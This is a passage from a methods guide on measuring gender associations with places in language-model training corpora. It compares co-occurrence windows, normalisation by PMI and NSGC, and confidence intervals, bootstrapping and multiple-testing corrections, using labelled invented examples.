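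Most of the same-sentence matches Su and colleagues count are probably relevant, but writers often mention a place in one sentence and the person in the next. They would not count "Maria walked into the kitchen. She put the kettle on", because "Maria" is not on the list and "she" is not in the same sentence as "kitchen".

A fixed window includes a set number of words on each side of the place word, even across sentence boundaries. In this example, five words on each side would be enough to find "she". The disadvantage is that a larger window contains more words about other people and places.

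Suppose women's words make up 60 percent of the gender words in the 20 words around "kitchen", and 40 percent in the rest of the text. Suppose also that gender words are equally frequent everywhere. In a window of 100 words, the women's share is then

(20 × 60% + 80 × 40%) / 100 = 44%.

In a window of 500 words, the figure is 40.8 percent, almost the same as in the rest of the text. These percentages are invented, but they show how a wide window can hide an association with a particular place.

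In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) counted gender words near mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama, the open collection that includes C4. They compared counts within windows of 20, 100, 200 and 500 words and across whole documents. A 100-word window covers 50 words on each side of the disease.

With a window of 100 words, 43 percent of disease mentions had a gender word nearby. The figure was 64 percent in books and 4.5 percent in scientific papers from arXiv, so the number of matches depends heavily on the kind of text. Men's words outnumbered women's overall, consistently across the window lengths but with some variation when Hansen and colleagues counted whole documents.

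That consistency offers limited reassurance, because an overall surplus of men's words would show up in a window of any size. To learn whether kitchens and garages differ in gender balance, a researcher has to check that the difference between them stays similar as the window grows.

In C4, a 500-word window often covers the whole page, because it reaches 250 words in each direction and more than half of C4's pages are shorter than that. If the program records only whether each gender appears, using whole pages also pulls the result towards an even split, because a long page is likely to contain both "he" and "she" and so adds one to each count.

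For places, counting gender words within the same sentence is a reasonable starting point. A window of about 20 words is a useful check because it can include a pronoun in the next sentence. If the two methods rank the places very differently, a researcher should read some of the passages that only one of them counts.

### Words that share neighbours

All of these counts measure direct co-occurrence, in which two words appear near each other, as "boat" and "dock" often do. Apsel and Jones (2025), in *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models*, compare it with indirect co-occurrence, in which two words appear near the same other words. For example, "boat" and "ship" may seldom appear together, but both appear near words such as "sail" and "harbour".

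Gender and places can be indirectly linked in the same way. If "garage" and "he" both often appear near "engine" and "tools", they are indirectly associated even if few sentences contain both. A language model can learn from direct or indirect co-occurrence, so equal counts of female and male words near "garage" do not rule out an association.

Apsel and Jones measured direct and indirect co-occurrence in a small part of C4, about 67 million tokens after they removed very common words and punctuation. They looked at the five words on each side of a term. For direct co-occurrence, they calculated how much more often two terms appeared together than their frequencies would predict. For indirect co-occurrence, they found the words most strongly associated with each of the two terms and measured how much the two sets overlapped.

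They repeated three well-known tests of gender stereotypes. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the text fits the stereotype:

| Test | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Men's names with careers, women's names with family | 1.67 | 1.40 |
| Mathematics with men, the arts with women | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| Science with men, the arts with women | 1.33 | 0.25 |

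All three direct effects were statistically significant, but only the first indirect effect was. For these stereotypes, counting words that appear together captures most of what the researchers could detect. For mental illness, however, they found a strong indirect effect (1.71) and no significant direct one, and they did not test places. Direct counts may therefore not be enough for every subject.

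Their method of preparing the text can also cause problems in a gender count. Standard lists of very common words include "he" and "she", so removing every word on such a list also removes the pronouns. Removing other words widens the window, since the fifth remaining word on either side may have been ten or more words away in the original sentence.

### Checking a sample by hand

Reading a sample of matches shows how often matches are counted correctly. The researcher should take a random sample for each place, with women's and men's matches in separate groups. For "garage", the sample might contain 200 sentences with a women's word and 200 with a men's word.

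Before reading the sentences, the researcher needs to write down what counts as a correct match. One reasonable rule is that "garage" must mean the place and the gender word must refer to somebody who is there or uses it. Under this rule, "He left her car in the garage" is correct in the men's group and wrong in the women's group. The rule should also cover difficult cases, such as "She never set foot in the garage".

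Two people should label the sentences independently. Su and colleagues did something similar to check GPT-4o's labels for the characters' roles in stories. Two linguists labelled 100 examples and agreed on 93. To allow for agreement by chance, which they put at 18.3 percent, they calculated

(0.93 − 0.183) / (1 − 0.183) = 0.914,

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The linguists then discussed the other seven and settled on a label for each. GPT-4o's labels matched the final ones 95 percent of the time.

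Precision is the proportion of matches that are correct. In an invented example, a program finds 6,000 sentences with "garage" and a women's word, and 9,000 with "garage" and a men's word. The readers judge 120 of the 200 women's matches correct, and 160 of the 200 men's.

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 6,000 | 9,000 | 40% |
| Precision in the sample | 60% | 80% | |
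| Estimated correct matches | 3,600 | 7,200 | 33% |

The correction lowers the women's share from 40 to 33 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 30 to 36 percent because precision was estimated from samples of limited size. If precision had been 60 percent for both genders, the share would have stayed at 40 percent, since errors change the share only when they affect one gender more than the other.

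The readers need a second sample to estimate how many people the count missed, because precision does not measure this. They draw it from all sentences with "garage", including those without a gender word on the list. For each sentence, they read enough of the surrounding text to see who is there, and note whether the program found that person.

Suppose the program found 75 percent of the women and 90 percent of the men, perhaps because more of the women appeared only by name. Dividing the corrected counts by these percentages gives 4,800 women and 8,000 men, and the women's share rises to 37.5 percent. This second correction reverses more than half of the first, so correcting only for false matches could make the estimate worse.

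A language model can label many more sentences than two people can. Gadhia and colleagues used one to identify the gender of the main character in 9,600 stories for which they already knew the answer. The model was right for 90.5 percent, chose the other gender for 5.5 percent and gave no gender for the rest.

They used a different classifier on their training data to label the gender of people in 15 occupations. It labelled most of the occupations predominantly male, even though words for women were slightly more common in the data as a whole. The overall balance of gender words in a text can therefore differ from the gender balance of the people connected with a particular term.

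But a labelling model may assume that a nurse is a woman or that somebody in a garage is a man. The sample given to human readers should include enough sentences about women in garages and men in kitchens to show whether the model makes more mistakes when a sentence goes against the stereotype.

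## Correcting for how often each gender is mentioned

Many collections of text contain more men's words than women's words, and this alone can make most places look male when a researcher compares them with an even split. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 million men's words and 500 million women's words. If bus stops have no special tie to either gender, women's words would make up about 33 percent of the gender words near mentions of a bus stop. A place reaches 50 percent only if a given women's word is twice as likely as a given men's word to appear near it.

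Thaler and colleagues did not correct their Dolma counts for how often each gender is mentioned. They scored each group of occupations by its average distance from an even split, where 0 means equal numbers of words for each gender and 0.5 means words for one gender only. Construction scored 0.37 and computing 0.32, while healthcare support scored 0.01 and cleaning 0.02. Taken at face value, these scores would make cleaning one of the least stereotyped kinds of work. Thaler and colleagues suggest that jobs associated with women look balanced because women appear less often in the data overall.

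### Raw and normalised shares

The raw share is women's part of all the gendered co-occurrences with a place. In an invented example, a program finds 60,000 sentences with "kitchen" and a men's word, and 50,000 with "kitchen" and a women's word. The raw share for women is

50,000 / (50,000 + 60,000) = 45%.

To get the normalised share, the researcher first divides each count by the number of times that gender's words occur in the corpus. With the totals above, there are 10 kitchen sentences for every 100,000 women's words and 6 for every 100,000 men's words. The normalised share for women is

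10 / (10 + 6) = 62.5%.

Men's words therefore have the larger raw share near "kitchen", but women's words have the larger normalised share. The 62.5 percent is the share women's words would have if the corpus mentioned both genders equally often and each gender's words were still as likely to appear near "kitchen". It does not measure what share of the people the text places in kitchens are women.

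Because men's words are twice as common in this corpus, the correction doubles the ratio of women's to men's co-occurrences for every place. The places therefore rank in the same order by raw share and by normalised share. Researchers need the correction to sort places into male and female, but not to rank them within one corpus.

An early correction of this kind comes from Herdağdelen and Baroni (2011), in *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*. They wanted to know which everyday actions people consider masculine or feminine, and used 5.2 million tweets by men and 5.9 million by women, with each user's gender guessed from the first name. For an action that appears n times, m of them in men's tweets, they compared m with the number expected from men's overall proportion p:

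score = (m − n × p) / √(n × p × (1 − p)).

The printed formula subtracts p, but the text describes the expected count, n × p. The denominator is the standard deviation, so the score is how many standard deviations the observed count is from the expected count.

Such a score depends on both the strength of an association and the amount of data. Among the 110,000 kitchen co-occurrences above, one would expect 73,333 with men's words, and the 60,000 found give a score of −85. A corpus a tenth of the size with the same proportions gives −27, although the normalised share would be 62.5 percent in both. A common place with a slight lean can therefore look more gendered than a rare place with a strong one.

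### Pointwise mutual information

Many researchers express the same correction through pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two terms appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ].

Here p(x, y) is the probability of finding x and y together, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each one anywhere. If the terms are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. A positive PMI means the terms appear together more often than they would by chance.

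To measure gender bias, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, subtract the PMI for men's words from the PMI for women's words. The difference has a simple form. Dividing p(women, kitchen) by p(women) gives p(kitchen | women), the probability of finding "kitchen" near a women's word. So

PMI(women, kitchen) = log [ p(kitchen | women) / p(kitchen) ]

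PMI(men, kitchen) = log [ p(kitchen | men) / p(kitchen) ].

Subtracting one logarithm from another is the same as dividing the quantities inside them, and p(kitchen) cancels:

PMI(women, kitchen) − PMI(men, kitchen) = log [ p(kitchen | women) / p(kitchen | men) ].

In the example, "kitchen" appears near 10 of every 100,000 women's words and 6 of every 100,000 men's words. Suppose the rate across the whole corpus is 8 in 100,000. With natural logarithms, the PMI is 0.22 for women and −0.29 for men, a difference of 0.51. This difference is the logarithm of 10/6, so it doesn't depend on the rate across the whole corpus.

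The PMI difference therefore does not depend on how often a place is mentioned, so a researcher can compare kitchens with wine cellars. Valentini and colleagues counted words within a window of 10 in English Wikipedia and found a PMI difference of 1.32 for "nurse". This means that "nurse" is 3.73 times as likely to appear near a women's word as near a men's word.

The PMI difference is undefined if a place never appears near one gender's words, because calculating it would require the logarithm of zero. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2023), a later version of the paper, avoids this by adding a small number to every co-occurrence count. It also warns that differences in word frequency can appear as bias in measures based on word embeddings.

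Normalised PMI divides the PMI by a quantity based on how common the target is, or how common the pair is. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021) compares several such measures on image labels. In theory, plain PMI does not depend on how common a label is, whereas normalised PMI does. The researchers preferred the normalised versions because these also ranked common labels highly, which helps someone looking for biases that affect many images. Normalised PMI is less helpful for comparing a common place with a rare one.

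### The NSGC formula and its unclear denominator

Su and colleagues call their corrected measure Normalized Spatial Gender Co-occurrence, or NSGC. For a place s, they count the sentences that contain both the place and a word for one gender, and call this number C. They divide it by a total T for the same gender:

R_women(s) = C_women(s) / T_women(s)

R_men(s) = C_men(s) / T_men(s)

They then calculate women's part of the two rates:

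NSGC_women(s) = R_women(s) / (R_women(s) + R_men(s)).

The NSGC for men has R_men(s) on top instead, so the two values always add up to 1.

The difficulty is T. Su and colleagues define it as "the total number of gender tokens g associated with s", without explaining "associated". It could mean all the gender words in the corpus, those in the pages fetched for the place, or those in the sentences that mention the place. Su and colleagues used the same wording in an earlier preprint. The choice matters a great deal for the invented kitchen:

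| Where T counts gender words | Men's words | Women's words | R for men | R for women | NSGC for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 1,000 million | 500 million | 0.00006 | 0.0001 | 62.5% |
| Retrieved kitchen pages | 400,000 | 500,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 40% |
| Kitchen sentences | 90,000 | 80,000 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 48% |

The same 110,000 co-occurrences make the kitchen clearly female, clearly male or nearly neutral.

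There is some evidence for each reading. Su and colleagues write in the main text that they normalise by the frequency of gender tokens to control for that frequency, which corpus-wide totals would do. But they write T as T(s), which suggests that it differs from place to place, and corpus-wide totals would be the same for all 62. They could also easily have counted the gender words in the 100,000 pages they had already fetched for each place. Someone with access to the corpus could calculate all three versions for a dozen places to see which matches the published charts.

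### What happens with totals from the retrieved pages

In the example, women's words make up 56 percent of the gender words on pages that mention kitchens, compared with 33 percent in the corpus. Dividing by the totals from these pages removes this difference, although it may be a large part of the association between women and kitchens.

One can split the corpus-wide result into two steps. A women's word is 2.5 times as likely as a men's word to be on one of the retrieved pages (500,000 out of 500 million, compared with 400,000 out of 1,000 million). On those pages, there are 10 kitchen sentences for every 100 women's words and 15 for every 100 men's words, a ratio of 0.67. Multiplying the two gives

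2.5 × 0.67 = 1.67,

which is the corpus-wide ratio of 10 to 6. Totals from the retrieved pages keep only the 0.67.

Suppose women's words outnumber men's by nine to one both in the sentences that mention a beauty salon and on the pages as a whole. If 90,000 sentences contain women's words and 10,000 contain men's, on pages with 900,000 women's words and 100,000 men's, the rate is 0.1 for each gender. The NSGC is then 50 percent, and the salon looks neutral. With corpus-wide totals, the NSGC would be 95 percent.

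Totals from the retrieved pages can be used to test a narrower question, whether women's words appear more than men's words in the kitchen sentences of pages that mention a kitchen. This could help a researcher separate the place from the topic of the page. For example, a page about family cooking may mention women throughout, with no difference between the kitchen sentences and the others. But the result provides little evidence about whether the corpus as a whole associates kitchens with women.

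### What happens with totals from the same sentences

If T counts only the gender words in the kitchen sentences, the result will usually be close to one half. Every sentence that adds one to C contains at least one gender word, so it also adds at least one to T. In the example, a sentence with any men's words has 1.5 of them on average (90,000 / 60,000), and a sentence with any women's words has 1.6. R is simply 1 divided by this average, and the women's share becomes

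1.5 / (1.5 + 1.6) = 48%.

The women's share no longer depends on the number of sentences. If the program had found ten times as many kitchen sentences with women's words, with the same average of 1.6 women's words in each, the share would still be 48 percent. The formula now measures how often writers repeat a gender's words within a sentence, and more repetition of women's words lowers the women's share. If both averages lie between 1.4 and 1.8, the share must be between 44 and 56 percent.

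The result differs from 50 percent only because C counts sentences while T counts words (tokens). If both counted words, C and T would be identical for these sentences, and every place would score exactly 50 percent.

The mismatch has much less effect with corpus-wide totals. Using words as the unit for both counts gives 80,000 out of 500 million for women and 90,000 out of 1,000 million for men, so the normalised share is 64 percent instead of 62.5. Using the same unit is still better, because the error grows if writers repeat one gender's words much more than the other's near certain places.

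Even the raw share depends on whether words or sentences are counted. Thaler and colleagues count gender words, so their formula would give 80,000 / (80,000 + 90,000), or 47 percent, for the kitchen sentences, compared with 45 percent when counting sentences. These two word counts would be the raw counts in their study and the denominators in one reading of NSGC, so a reader comparing the studies has to check what each number represents.

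### How the normalised share relates to PMI

With corpus-wide totals, NSGC and the PMI difference contain the same information. If both counts use the same unit, the rate R for women estimates p(kitchen | women), and the rate for men estimates p(kitchen | men). The PMI difference, d, is therefore the logarithm of R_women / R_men. Dividing the top and bottom of the NSGC formula by R_women gives

NSGC_women = 1 / (1 + R_men / R_women) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

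Anyone who knows d can calculate the share, and the other way round. In the table below, the raw shares are for a corpus with twice as many men's words as women's:

| PMI difference | Women's rate / men's rate | Normalised share | Raw share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.69 | 0.5 | 33% | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.51 | 1.67 | 62.5% | 45% |
| 0.69 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 1.39 | 4 | 80% | 67% |

The normalised share for "nurse" in Wikipedia is 79 percent. The share is easier to explain to people who don't work with logarithms, while the PMI difference is easier to use in calculations because equally strong associations with women or men differ only in sign.

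The other two versions of NSGC cannot be calculated from the corpus-wide PMI difference. If the retrieved kitchen pages had contained 800,000 men's words and 400,000 women's words, the version that divides by those totals would have risen from 40 to 62.5 percent. The PMI difference would have stayed at 0.51, because the kitchen sentences and the corpus totals would not have changed. These two versions can also rank places differently from the raw shares, because they divide by a different pair of totals for each place.

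The corpus-wide version also works with a random sample of the pages that mention a kitchen. Sampling shrinks both rates by about the same factor, so the difference between the PMIs for the two genders would still be right, even though each PMI would be wrong.

### Choosing the right totals

The totals have to use the same word lists as the co-occurrence counts. If a researcher includes "guy" in the men's list for the co-occurrence counts but not for the totals, the rate for men will be too high everywhere. The totals also have to come from the same version of the text. The WIMBD index for C4 may hold the unfiltered pages, so dividing its counts by totals from the filtered C4 would give a fair comparison only if the filters had removed women's and men's words in equal proportion.

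Getting corpus-wide totals is cheap, since they require only the frequencies of thirty words.

Another option is to add up the gendered co-occurrences for all the places on the list and use those sums as the totals. Herdağdelen and Baroni did the equivalent for actions, calculating their proportion p from all the action phrases in the tweets rather than from all the words. Suppose the 62 places together have 3 million co-occurrences with men's words and 2 million with women's. The kitchen's normalised share is then 56 percent, so it leans towards women compared with the other places on the list.

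That may be closer to what a researcher wants to know, since text about places may mention men more than other text does. But the result depends on which places are on the list. A few very common words such as "study" and "bank", which often don't refer to places, could make up much of the total. Adding or dropping them would shift the results for all the other places up or down without changing their order.

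It is also possible to correct twice. *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* compares a word's probability near women's words and men's words, using

P(w | g) = [ c(w, g) / Σ c(w_i, g) ] / [ c(g) / Σ c(w_i) ].

The numerator is the number of co-occurrences of word w with gender g, divided by the number of co-occurrences of all words with that gender. This already corrects for frequency, because a gender whose words appear twice as often also has about twice as many co-occurrences in total. The denominator is the frequency of the gender's words, so dividing by it corrects for frequency a second time.

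The kitchen's ratio of women to men would rise from 1.67 to 3.33, and its normalised share from 62.5 to 77 percent. The neutral bus stop would get 67 percent. The paper reports that, of the three corpora it tests, Penn Treebank has the least even balance between men's and women's words, followed by WikiText-2 and then news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The average size of the bias scores falls in the same order, from 0.83 to 0.80 to 0.72. If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, the double correction could explain some of that pattern, because it adds a larger error where the imbalance is larger.

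### When to correct

Normalising removes the overall imbalance in how often each gender is mentioned, which some researchers would also count as bias. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019) calculated scores with and without normalising for a sample of Daily Mail articles with about 8 million tokens. For each gender-neutral word, they took the logarithm of the ratio between its co-occurrences with male words and with female words, ignored the sign, and averaged the results. The score was 0.340 on raw counts and 0.213 after dividing by the frequency of each gender's words.

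The correction removed more than a third of the raw score. A corpus with 1.4 men's words for every women's word, and no association between gender and anything else, would also have a raw score of about 0.34, but its corrected score would be zero. The raw score alone cannot distinguish such a corpus from the Daily Mail sample. Qian and colleagues note that a text that mentions one gender more often is arguably biased for that reason, and they separately report the ratio of men's to women's words in the text their models generated.

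Their results also include a case in which the two scores moved in opposite directions. They trained one ordinary model and another with the method from *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, which tries to remove gender from the numbers that represent each word, and then measured the text that each model wrote:

| | Men's words per women's word | Raw score | Corrected score |
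|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.415 | 0.531 | 0.282 |
| Model trained to reduce bias | 1.028 | 0.381 | 0.329 |

The method reduced bias by 28 percent on the raw score but increased it by 17 percent on the corrected score. Either score alone would be misleading, because the model afterward mentioned women almost as often as men, but its associations between gender and particular words had become somewhat stronger.

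For predicting what a language model will write, there is a good argument for the raw share. When the text mentions a kitchen, what matters is the probability of a women's word given "kitchen", and this includes the base rate. The relation between the two kinds of measure is

p(women | kitchen) / p(men | kitchen) = [ p(kitchen | women) / p(kitchen | men) ] × [ p(women) / p(men) ].

In the example, this is 0.83 = 1.67 × 0.5, where 0.83 is the ratio behind the raw share, 1.67 is the ratio behind the normalised share, and 0.5 is the base rate. A model that copied these proportions would choose a men's word 55 percent of the time near "kitchen" and 67 percent of the time in general. The word "kitchen" would make the model more likely to choose a women's word, but it would still choose a men's word more often.

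The raw share is therefore relevant to which gender a model names, and the normalised share to how much mentioning a place affects this. Neither predicts the model's output exactly, because the model uses all the preceding text, not just one word.

The same distinction applies to tests of models. Qian and colleagues compared the probabilities of "man" and "woman" after phrases such as "The doctor is a", and the probabilities of "doctor" after "He is a" and "She is a". They point out that the overall difference in frequency between men's and women's words affects the first type of test more. A model could give "man" a higher probability than "woman" after every occupation because "man" is the more common word, but that would have much less effect on whether "doctor" is more probable after "He is a" or "She is a".

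Ignoring how often each gender is mentioned can make a result seem more puzzling than it is. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, tested 28 language models on sentences without strongly gendered words. They measured a word's association with gender as its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "she" minus its PMI with "he" in the Pile, a public training corpus. They wrote new test sentences starting from words that scored between −0.263 and 0.263, such as "time", "dormitory" and "decision". If they used natural logarithms, this range corresponds to normalised shares from 43 to 57 percent.

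Each sentence had a version with "he" and one with "she", and a model passed on a sentence if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models passed on only 9 to 41 percent of the sentences. For "We appreciate that he's here" and its counterpart with "she", 22 of the 28 models assigned a higher probability to the "he" version. Belem and colleagues expected models that learn the distribution of their training text to favor neither version, because the words in the sentences are not associated with either gender.

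But a PMI difference of zero only means that a word leaves the base rate unchanged. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in the training text, a model that has learned this should make "he" about twice as probable in a neutral sentence, so it would fail the test every time. This may explain part of the result, including the consistent preference for men that Belem and colleagues found in two older sets of sentences about occupations. They would need to compare the preferences with the frequencies of "he" and "she" in similar sentences from the corpus to find out how much it explains.

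The Dolma results fit the view that base rates carry over into models. Thaler and colleagues found that the OLMo model, before any training on instructions, mentioned men more than women for most occupations, similar to the pattern in the raw counts from its training data. They also found a strong correlation between the data and the model, but this does little to show which share to use. Both shares put the occupations in the same order, so either would probably correlate strongly with the model.

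Later training can weaken the link with the base rate. In the OLMo 3 instruction data that Gadhia and colleagues examined, women's words make up 52 percent of the gender words, so correcting for frequency would lower a raw female share of 50 percent only to 48 percent. After training on these data, the odds that the model made a character female were 2.3 times those of the base model. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the small surplus of women's words cannot explain this increase.

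### What to report

A study should report the raw share and the normalised share for every place, along with the numbers behind them. For the invented kitchen, these would be:

| Quantity | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with "kitchen" and a gender word | 50,000 | 60,000 | 45% (raw) |
| Gender words in the whole corpus | 500 million | 1,000 million | 33% (base rate) |
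| Kitchen sentences per 100,000 gender words | 10 | 6 | 62.5% (normalised) |

Men appear more often than women both in the corpus as a whole and near mentions of kitchens, but the imbalance is smaller near kitchens. The logarithm of 10/6 expresses this comparison in terms of PMI.

The report also needs to name the version of the corpus and state whether each number counts sentences, words or pages. If the researcher normalised by anything other than corpus-wide totals, readers need those other totals as well. For 62 places and corpus-wide totals, that makes 124 counts and two totals, which fit in a one-page appendix.

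## Checking that a measured imbalance is real

In the invented kitchen example, the rate of co-occurrence is 1.67 times as high for women's words as for men's. Before drawing conclusions from that ratio, a researcher has to rule out chance, a few repetitive websites and faults in the measure as explanations.

### A confidence interval from four counts

Valentini and colleagues show that the PMI difference is almost equal to the logarithm of an odds ratio, for which statisticians have a standard confidence interval. With corpus-wide totals, and with each kitchen sentence treated as one gender word, the counts are:

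| | Near "kitchen" | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's words | 50,000 | 499,950,000 | 500,000,000 |
| Men's words | 60,000 | 999,940,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The odds that a women's word is near "kitchen" are 50,000 to 499,950,000. Dividing these by the odds for men's words gives an odds ratio of 1.66673, while the ratio of the two rates is 1.66667. The two ratios are so close because very few women's or men's words are near "kitchen".

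The standard error of the logarithm is the square root of the sum of one over each of the four inner cells. The two "elsewhere" cells are so large that they add almost nothing, which leaves

SE ≈ √(1/50,000 + 1/60,000) = 0.0061.

The 95 percent interval for the PMI difference is 0.511 ± 1.96 × 0.0061, or 0.499 to 0.523. Taking exponentials gives a ratio between 1.65 and 1.69, which corresponds to a normalised share between 62.2 and 62.8 percent. Dividing 0.511 by its standard error of 0.0061 gives a test statistic of 84, well beyond the ±1.96 threshold for significance at the 5 percent level.

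If the program has counted every page in C4, the 50,000 is an exact figure for C4, and it is not obvious what the interval means. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* treats the counts as the outcome of a random process that could have produced somewhat different text, so the interval describes web writing of the kind C4 contains. Koplenig, in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, objects that classical tests assume random sampling and that corpora are not random samples. The objection is sound, but the formula still gives a rough lower limit on the noise.

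The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the choice of gender words. Some researchers test for that by repeatedly shuffling words between the women's and men's lists and recalculating the bias. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* compares this shuffling test with the odds-ratio test on 50 first names in Wikipedia. Only one name was significant even at the 10 percent level under the shuffling test, which was applied to a measure based on word embeddings, while most were significant under the odds-ratio test. The shuffling test has little power with eight words on each list, and it tests the effect of the choice of gender words, which the odds-ratio test does not.

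### Sentences from the same page

The interval of 1.65 to 1.69 is too narrow because the formula treats the 110,000 co-occurrences as independent. A single blog post may contain ten sentences with "kitchen" and "she" because its writer chose to describe a grandmother's cooking. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, points out that a word may appear several times in some texts and not at all in others, and that researchers routinely ignore this when they compare word frequencies.

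A simple figure shows how serious the clustering is. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) describes a measure from the linguist Kenneth Church:

γ = 1 − p₁ / (1 − p₀),

where p₀ is the proportion of texts without the word and p₁ the proportion with exactly one occurrence. If 1 percent of pages mention a kitchen and 0.4 percent mention it exactly once, γ is 0.6, so 60 percent of the pages that use the word use it again.

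The remedy is to resample whole pages, using the bootstrap. For each page with at least one match, the program counts the kitchen sentences with a women's word and those with a men's word. It then draws the same number of pages at random, with replacement, so some pages appear more than once and others not at all. It adds up the counts for the drawn pages and recalculates the ratio, then repeats the draw and the calculation a thousand times or more. The middle 95 percent of the resulting ratios form the interval. The corpus-wide totals can stay fixed because they would hardly change from one draw to the next.

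Suppose every matching page had ten kitchen sentences, and the ten on any one page all used words for the same gender. There would then be only a tenth as many independent observations as the formula assumes, and the variance would be ten times as large. The standard error would rise from 0.0061 to 0.019, and the interval would widen to 1.61 to 1.73. Even with this extreme clustering within pages, "kitchen" would still lean clearly towards women.

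### Pages from the same template

Resampling pages does not help if the pages are near-copies of one another, like the template pages in C4. Elazar and colleagues found those by plotting the number of pages of each length. The curve should be smooth, so a spike at one length suggests that a template produced many of the pages there.

A property site might describe 5,000 flats with the sentence "The kitchen is every mother's dream", each time with a different address in the surrounding sentences. C4's filter removes repeated text only when three sentences in a row are identical, so all 5,000 copies could survive. Without them, the women's count would be 45,000 and the ratio 1.5, well outside even the wider interval. The bootstrap would not reveal the problem, because it would treat the 5,000 pages as if they had been written independently.

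A researcher can replace numbers and names with a placeholder, list the most frequent matching sentences, and count each one only once. Sampling whole websites instead of pages also helps, since most copies of a template are probably on one site. If either method changes the ratio much, the original figure depended on a few sources.

For the kitchen, the choice of denominator matters more than the choice of confidence interval. Even the wider interval runs only from 61.6 to 63.4 percent as a normalised share, while using totals from the retrieved pages or the kitchen sentences as the denominator would give 40 or 48 percent. Confidence intervals do not account for the error from a wrong denominator, and a larger corpus does not reduce it.

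### Places that seldom appear

Sampling error matters much more for places that are rarely mentioned. Suppose "wine cellar" appears in four sentences with a women's word and two with a men's word. With the same corpus totals, the ratio is 4, much larger than the kitchen's. But the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 22, so the data are compatible with no association.

Many words have no matches for one gender, as Belem and colleagues found in the Pile. There, 66.1 percent of the words occur near "he", 43.9 percent near "she" and 42.2 percent near both. This leaves 23.9 percent that occur near "he" but never near "she", and only 1.6 percent that occur near "she" but never near "he". Some of the "he" matches are a Spanish verb form, but we would expect more zeros for "she" in any corpus where it is the less common word.

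Smoothing avoids zero counts by adding a small number to every count, but the result then depends on the number chosen. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* uses 0.5. For a place with 20 men's matches and no women's matches, adding 0.5 makes the women's rate about a twentieth of the men's, while adding 0.01 would make it a thousandth. The data are the same in both cases, so the researcher should not rank such a place, or should at least show how its rank depends on the number added.

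Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, faced a similar problem when they looked for the words that best separated Democrats from Republicans in United States Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000. Ranking words by the difference between the two parties' proportions put very common words, such as "to" and "the", at the top. Ranking them by odds ratio favoured obscure words. The odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, but for "April" they were 7.4 times as high. Leaving out words below a minimum frequency does not solve this, because the most extreme scores then come from words just above the limit.

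Their solution adds imaginary observations, known as a prior, and then takes the standard error into account. For a word that occurs y₁ times among one group's n₁ words and y₂ times among the other's n₂, the score is

δ = log [ (y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a) ] − log [ (y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a) ].

Here a is the number of imaginary occurrences of the word, and A is the total of these for all words. The variance of δ is approximately 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a), and dividing δ by its square root gives a z-score. Words that fit the political debate ranked high by z-score, with Republicans talking about the baby and Democrats about the woman and her right to choose.

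Monroe and colleagues then recommend a prior based on each word's expected frequency in ordinary speech, so that common words get more imaginary occurrences than rare ones. *X-Blocks* (2026) applies the method to explanations of what automated vehicles do, with imaginary counts based on each word's frequency in the whole corpus.

For a list of places, it is simpler to add a fixed number of imaginary sentences. The formula allows a different value of a for each group, so the researcher could add ten women's and twenty men's matches to every place, to match the corpus's base rate. The ratio for "wine cellar" then falls from 4 to 1.27, while the kitchen's stays at 1.67. The thirty added sentences move a place's ratio towards "no association" unless the place has enough real matches to outweigh them. Thirty is arbitrary, and a larger number would move the ratios further.

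It also helps to count synonyms, such as "cinema" and "movie theater", together. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* gives the example of "nurture", which had a measurable gender bias in Wikipedia, and its rarer synonym "nourish", which had no significant one. Someone who looked up only "nourish" could not tell whether the word had no bias or there was too little data to detect it.

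Standard errors also help when a researcher compares many terms. The same paper correlated the gender bias of occupations in text with the percentage of women who work in them. Giving less weight to occupations with large standard errors raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.79 in Wikipedia and from 0.66 to 0.81 in film and television subtitles. For first names in Wikipedia, similar weighting slightly lowered the correlation, from 0.78 to 0.75.

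### Testing 62 places at once

If no place had any link with gender, testing each of the 62 places at the 5 percent level would still produce about three significant results. The chance of at least one false positive would be 96 percent if the tests were independent.

The strictest common correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, here 62, so each place needs a p-value below 0.0008. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* uses the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 1/62 of 5 percent, the next with 2/62, and so on. Every place up to the last p-value below its limit counts as significant. On average, no more than about 5 percent of those places should be false alarms.

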